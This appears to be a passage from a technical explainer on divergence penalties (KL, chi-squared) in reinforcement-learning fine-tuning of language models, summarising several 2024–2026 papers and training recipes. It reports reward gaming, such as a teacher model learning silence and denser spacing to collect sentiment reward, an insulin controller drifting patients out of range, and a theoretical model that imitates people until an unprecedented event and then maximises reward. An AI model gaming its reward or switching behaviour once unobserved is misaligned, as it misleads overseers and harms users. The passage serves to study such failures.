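All these limits measure distance from the reference model, which may be a poor guide to good behaviour. Pretraining makes it an imitator of the people who wrote its training data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator does not mean staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. This error adds only 0.001 nats to the pretraining loss, so pretraining barely corrects it. A tuned model identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but its reverse KL from the people is infinite.

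Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves its starting weight. For every hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts that people will maximise the reward. If this change adds 20 bits to the shortest program, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. No evidence from before the event can reduce that ratio, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then.

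A tuned model that starts maximising the reward after the event therefore has a reverse KL of at most about 14 nats (20 · ln 2), however long it continues. The imitator constrains the tuned model only weakly here because it does not rule out behaviour it has no evidence against. More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows extremely slowly.

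The limit depends heavily on the size of the addition, which has to describe the event, the reward and a method of searching for high-reward actions. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of this description small, but an addition of 1,000 bits would raise the limit to 693 nats, far more than most fine-tuning runs use. They also acknowledge that real language models are not ideal imitators.

Their experiment tests part of the argument. Mixtral, an open language model, played a student in a written conversation, and a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and Mixtral was also the reference model. A fixed penalty was hard to tune, so they built a network whose total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

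The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. With a divergence of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Most of its divergence came in the first few turns, since silence becomes easy to predict once a conversation has been silent for a while. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's transcripts better than the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time, and better than the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time.

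If a model adopts a behaviour almost every time with a divergence of only 10 nats, that behaviour must have a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000 under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly meet a student's remarks with silence. With the same total divergence, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20, so they advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token. The experiment shows that a model can reach simple, unhelpful behaviour with little divergence. The theoretical argument also requires that the best strategies for gaining reward be simple in general, which the experiment does not show.

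One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about how people act. If three such hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probability left over is the chance that it asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a limit on reverse KL from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a language model, so the proposal remains untested.

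### Chi-squared penalties and limits on visited states

One response to these problems is to charge more for making rare answers common. The reverse KL penalty charges for the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. The chi-squared divergence charges for the ratio itself:

χ²(tuned || reference) = Σ_y tuned(y) · ( tuned(y) / reference(y) ) − 1

Raising an answer's probability from 50% to 60% gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.04 and a reverse KL of 0.02. Raising it from one in a million to 50% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000 and a reverse KL of about 6.2.

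Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to prevent over-optimisation, so they add half the chi-squared divergence to it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum under KL alone can make an answer up to 22,026 times as probable, while the combined penalty limits the increase to about 11 times. They prove that their method needs enough data only on the kinds of answers a good model would give, whereas standard methods need it on every kind of answer the model could learn to give.

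The same property makes it harder to learn good answers that start out rare. In the earlier example, the reference model gives the only rewarded answer 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, that answer can rise to 99.6% under a KL penalty, but only to about 9% under the penalty of Huang and colleagues. Lowering β to about 0.009 brings it to 99.6% under their penalty too, and no answer can then become more than about 110 times as probable as it was in the reference model. A harmful answer with the top reward and a starting probability of one in a million would stay near 0.01%, compared with about 2% under the KL penalty at β = 0.1.

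Cohen and colleagues argue that total variation is a worse choice than KL. Under a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more common, regardless of their original probability. A limit of 0.01 would let an action's probability rise from zero to 1%.

For systems that act over many steps, a penalty can also compare the situations that two models reach instead of their actions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated insulin pump. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes any single action, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Under the chain rule, a tiny divergence per step adds up to a large total over thousands of steps.

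They prove a guarantee for the chi-squared divergence between visited states and actions. Let c be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under the reference model's behaviour, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/c) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) )

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. At a divergence of 4, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

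In the insulin simulation, a controller trained with a KL penalty on actions did slightly worse than the original. When the penalty applied to visited states and actions, chi-squared closed 86% of the gap between the original controller and one trained on the true reward, and KL closed 81%. So the choice of what to compare mattered much more than the choice of divergence. For a chatbot trained on single answers, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states and actions. Its true reward was 16.37 before training, 9.16 after training with no penalty, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. The difference between KL and chi-squared is smaller than the spread between KL runs. For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer would not know.

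### Keeping or dropping the penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models without penalising divergence from a reference model. Luo and colleagues note that DAPO (a variant of GRPO) and GSPO both omit this penalty so that models can learn more. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty raised the average score on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions by 2.4 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights and by 1.9 points for one with 7 billion.

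Developers of agents give similar reasons for dropping the penalty. Lambert says the GLM-5 team did so to speed up improvement. He also describes TMax (2026), a recipe he co-wrote for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. The instability appeared in tasks with more than ten turns and was absent below five. Lambert attributes it to differences between the model being trained and the version that generated the text. Limits such as DPPO's address those differences directly, while a penalty towards the original model does not.

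Lambert also argues that rewards from automatic checks are much harder to over-optimise than those from reward models. This is a good reason to use a weaker penalty on tasks such as mathematics, where a wrong answer rarely passes the check. Even without a penalty, the divergence does not necessarily grow without limit. In one such GRPO run that he shows, with a seven-billion-parameter model, the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing over about a million episodes.

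A more accurate reward does not protect abilities that the reward does not measure. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* reports gains on reasoning benchmarks, and the TMax comparison covers reward and stability, so neither shows what happens to a model's other behaviour.

Other developers keep the penalty in some form. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that it can stabilise asynchronous training, in which a model learns from answers generated by much older versions of itself. The DeepSeek-V3.2 team varies the penalty's strength by domain and uses little or none for mathematics. ProRL periodically resets the reference model, so the limits in this section apply only to the change since the last reset.
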